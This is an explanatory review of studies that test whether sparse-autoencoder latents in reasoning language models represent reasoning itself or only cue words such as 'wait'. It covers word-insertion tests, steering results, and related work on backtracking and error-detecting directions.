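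The 64-token limit may also make the study weaker evidence about latents like Galichin's. If the team kept the start of each trace, the candidates come mostly from passages where a model restates the problem and plans its answer. Doubt and re-checking usually come later.

### Inserting the words into ordinary text

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens and short phrases on which it fired most strongly in the traces. They inserted a few of these into ordinary texts, for example three tokens into a 64-token text, and measured d again, now between texts with and without the insertion. They tried eight ways of inserting the words and used the one with the largest effect. They counted a d of at least 0.2 as a response to words and a d of at least 0.8 as a strong response.

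| Model | Latents that responded (%) | Latents that responded strongly (%) | Remaining latents examined further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 45–83 | 23–54 | 117 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72–90 | 39–66 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59–77 | 25–46 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67–83 | 26–37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43–46 | 6–8 | 40 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43–56 | 1–2 | 40 |

The first three models account for the 14 main settings, each a combination of a model, a layer and a set of traces. The abstract's range of 45% to 90% covers only these 14. The last three models add six settings. In two more, the team ranked the latents of Gemma 3 4B by other measures and got 95% and 96%, which brings the total to 22 settings.

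The threshold of 0.2 is lenient, and in the Gemma 2 models hardly any latent responded strongly. In the distilled DeepSeek model, though, the candidates' activity on the math traces differed between real reasoning and ordinary text by an average d of 0.68, and inserting a few words raised it by 0.90.

Inserted words explained less of the latents' activity in Gemma 3 12B at layer 22. Ma and colleagues write that insertion brought activity there to parity with reasoning text, and the averages are nearly equal (550 and 558). But the medians are 26 on ordinary text, 69 after insertion and 144 on reasoning traces, so at the median the words closed about a third of the gap.

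The paper doesn't report inserting random words as a control. In the one setting it analyzes in detail, putting the chosen words at the start of the text worked best for 70% of the latents. Any out-of-place word there might disturb some latents.

### Searching for counterexamples

Some latents didn't respond to inserted words. Ma and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro up to 20 of these latents per setting, along with the texts that activate them. Gemini guessed what pattern each latent detects, then wrote five non-reasoning passages that contain the pattern and five rewordings of real traces that avoid it. A passage counted as a false alarm if the latent reached more than half of its highest activation on the original traces. A rewording counted as a miss if the latent stayed below 5% of that highest activation. The search stopped after three false alarms and three misses, or after ten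 rounds, and Gemini then gave a verdict.

Gemini rejected all 248 latents from the main settings and all 126 from the others. Most took no more than two rounds.

Some of the published examples are convincing evidence that the latents track words rather than reasoning. Latent 4010 in Gemma 3 4B fires on the "I" in "First, I need to", equally strongly whether the sentence is about a math problem or wiping a table. Latent 13118 responds to words like "separately" and "individually", including in instructions for packing china.

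Others depend on what one counts as reasoning. One false alarm for latent 282 is a passage that sets out how to review a novel, first the author's aims and then the themes, but a planning latent should fire on that. Some rewordings also change more than the wording. One trace for latent 491 describes how the writer will approach a question about multilingual software. The rewording drops this plan and just asserts that translation alone isn't enough, so a planning latent should stop firing.

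Ma and colleagues also don't report a positive control, such as running the same search on a latent with a well-supported label, like the one for coffee in Llama 3.1 8B. With up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample, a capable model might find them for almost any latent, so zero out of 248 is hard to interpret without that comparison. Gemini also gave lower confidence ratings for the only reasoning model, marking just 14 of 20 rejections on the math traces as high confidence. Those latents came from the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained, but Ma and colleagues chose their own candidates and didn't single out the ones Galichin and colleagues had steered with.

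### Why an SAE might prefer words

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect such results. They treat the activity on a reasoning trace as the sum of a cue, such as the presence of "wait", which always points in the same direction, and the rest of the reasoning, whose direction differs in every trace.

Suppose both parts have length 3, and the second, the reasoning part, is spread over 100 directions, each with its own latent. With the sparsity weight λ set to 1, the penalty moves every latent 0.5 closer to zero and sets those below 0.5 to zero. The cue's latent drops from 3 to 2.5. The other latents are typically about 0.3, so most of them become zero, and the SAE keeps on average only about 3% of the reasoning part's squared length.

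This conclusion assumes that reasoning, apart from its cue words, has no direction shared across traces. If the language model had a fixed direction for "this result looks wrong", an SAE could represent it as efficiently as the word "wait". Ma and colleagues describe their theoretical model as simplified and use it only to motivate the experiments.

### Three latents turned up in Gemma 3 12B

In a small steering test, Ma and colleagues took the three latents with the highest d on the math traces at layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B and added each one at twice its maximum activation.

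| Latent turned up | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 37.9 |
| 1053 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| 578 | 26.7 | 33.3 |

The abstract calls these changes minimal, but that is true only for latent 578. Steering with latent 1053 pushed the GPQA score far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. On AIME, the unsteered model solved eight of the 30 problems, and the steered versions solved six, three and eight. The team tested one steering strength and no control latents, so the losses may come from the general damage that strong steering also did to Phi-3 Mini.

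Ma and colleagues don't base their conclusion on this table, because they think accuracy under steering can't show what a latent represents. Accuracy could rise even if the latent isn't about reasoning, since adding a word such as "wait" can also raise it. In the error-correction test by Fang and colleagues, that word alone fixed some of the wrong answers. Steering a genuine reasoning latent could also lower accuracy, because setting it to twice its maximum could ruin the text.

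### One "however" in a proof and in a film review

A hypothetical latent might fire on "however" both in a proof ("However, we assumed that n is even") and in a film review ("The plot is thin. However, the acting is superb"). It could represent the word itself or a contrast with the preceding text. Its firing in the film review rules out a latent specific to mathematical reasoning, but doesn't show which of these two it represents.

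Suppose a model has just written that 17 × 24 is 398, and we turn the latent up. If the latent represents the word "However", the model writes that word, and a natural continuation is to check the product and find 408. If the latent represents a change of course, the model reconsiders its result and also finds 408, quite possibly starting with "However". The two transcripts could be identical, so we need other experiments to tell the hypotheses apart.

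| Experiment | If the latent stands for the word | If it stands for a change of course |
|---|---|---|
| Steer, but block "however" and its synonyms | The extra checks mostly disappear | The extra checks continue in other words |
| Insert "however" without steering | About as many extra checks as with steering | Fewer extra checks than with steering |
| Steer during a film review | More sentences with "however" | More reversals of opinion, with or without "however" |

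Fang and colleagues ran something close to the second experiment. Directly raising the probability of backtracking keywords made the distilled Llama model backtrack more in 30% of AIME solutions, while turning up a single latent did so in 69%. Steering with a dense vector did so in 67%, so the advantage isn't particular to SAEs. The comparison also can't show that the latent represents more than words, because the latent is at the last layer.

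### Two replies to the study

One reply is that a word may be how the model changes course. A latent that only makes "wait" more likely can still cause a real check a few tokens later, as the model continues from that word. Galichin's word ban sharply lowered the distilled model's AIME score, which suggests that such words matter.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) supports the idea that latents for single words affect the model's output. In six models and three families of SAEs, removing a latent that fires on one token lowered the model's score for that token. The latent's layer determined whether the effect spread through later layers or acted directly on the output. But the same token could depend on its latent in one family of SAEs and hardly at all in another.

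Ma and colleagues largely accept this reply. They write that wording and reasoning are coupled rather than opposed, and that their results leave room for latents that mix the two or for reasoning spread over many latents. But they object to the label. A latent for "wait" might start useful checks, but it would also fire on a sign asking visitors to wait, so calling it a reflection latent would mislead people who use it to detect reflection.

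The other reply is that Ma and colleagues chose their candidates by activity alone. Arad and colleagues had already shown that latents with a clear effect on the output are mostly not the ones that respond most clearly to the input. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) similarly found that, among ten latents that respond to people's names, removing the more selective ones tended to have less effect (a correlation of −0.56), though with so few latents that could be chance.

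Fang's latents passed a steering test that was never run on Ma's candidates, but nobody seems to have run the word test on Fang's latents. They might do badly on it, because Fang and colleagues kept only latents that promote at least two keywords. The latent that He and colleagues amplified to start step-by-step answers passed a milder test, because it was barely active on a prompt that imitated the format without any calculation. But it was also barely active in real step-by-step answers.

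*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, compares the two kinds of evidence. Steering results can show that a latent changes a model's traces or strategies, while tests that insert words or reword text can challenge the claim that the same latent represents abstract reasoning.

### Backtracking without the word "wait"

If SAE latents track words more than reasoning, the cause could be the model or the SAE. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the SAE. It contrasts "Please wait by the entrance", which contains the cue word "wait" but no backtracking, with "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which backtracks without the cue. An ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct the activity at every token, which rewards it for recording the exact word. Wang and colleagues instead averaged the activity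 over stretches of 32 to 512 tokens and trained an SAE to reconstruct the average.

They trained both kinds of SAE on the same billion tokens, with 65,536 latents each, at layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. When they removed the cue words from backtracking passages, the new SAE still caught 66% of the passages, while two token-by-token SAEs each caught under 5%. In a random sample of 1,000 latents, 34.8% of the new SAE's latents represented a general concept rather than a surface pattern, compared with 17.2% for a standard SAE.

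This supports Ma's finding about ordinary SAEs but counts against the stronger claim that the model itself represents only words. The model's activations contained information about backtracking, and the usual training method mostly missed it. Qwen3.5-9B-Base hasn't had reasoning training, so it is unclear whether the same holds for the long traces of a reasoning model.

### Suppression in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*

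In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, published in August 2026, Cheng and colleagues reduced three latents in the distilled Qwen model and did not increase any.

Latent 4416 is the most interesting for this dispute. Cheng and colleagues say it monitors exploration and self-correction. It fires on "Maybe this approach isn't working", but also on "8.97 squared is about 80.4609", which contains none of the usual reasoning words. So it doesn't simply detect the word "wait", though it might respond to trial calculations.

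| Latent reduced | Change in phrases such as "wait", per 1,000 tokens | Change in length | Change in share of distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +34.2 | +454% | −63% |
| 4416 | −19.4 | +410% | −37% |
| 8893 | −4.3 | +107% | −42% |

Reducing latent 4416 removed many of the hesitant phrases, as its description predicts, but made the output five times as long. Because the math formatting was damaged, Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning and formatting depend on the same latents. But they chose the three latents for their high total activity, so the model may use these latents for many purposes, and removing any of them could damage it. The study has no control latent and reports no accuracy. The drop in distinct words is also partly an effect of length, because longer texts repeat more words.

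More importantly, Cheng and colleagues measured self-monitoring by counting 16 phrases, including "wait", "hmm" and "let me". These counts can't distinguish a model that checks its work less from one that checks it using other words.

### A direction that responds to unacknowledged errors

Other evidence comes from an independent researcher's weekend project, posted to a forum, on the same distilled Qwen model. The researcher cut each of the model's solutions to math problems about halfway through and made a copy with the last number wrong. Of about 49,000 pairs, the researcher kept the roughly 21,000 in which the error made words such as "Wait" and "But" much more likely to come next. The researcher then computed a direction, the difference between the average layer 20 activity on the wrong copies and on the correct ones.

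This direction is a dense steering vector, not an SAE latent, and the model is a small distilled version of R1. Holding the direction at a high value made the model correct nonexistent mistakes. Holding it at a low value made the model continue without correcting real ones, including a claim that the capital of France is Tokyo.

The direction was more active on the wrong number, before the model had written any "wait". In the model's own solutions, the highest activation the researcher found was on a clear error that the written reasoning never corrected. A detector for reasoning words couldn't have responded to that error, because there were no such words there.

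This interpretation is uncertain, partly because the researcher selected the pairs by their effect on "Wait" and "But". The direction slightly promotes those words by itself, although most of its effect passes through later layers. A wrong number is also unexpected, so the direction might track surprise. The post shows a few examples and doesn't measure how often the direction fires on correct steps or misses errors.

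If the finding holds up, errors in many different problems share one direction, which contradicts the assumption in Ma's theoretical model. An SAE trained on layer 20 could in principle learn that direction, but Cheng's SAE reads layer 13. The researcher didn't compare the direction with any SAE's latents.
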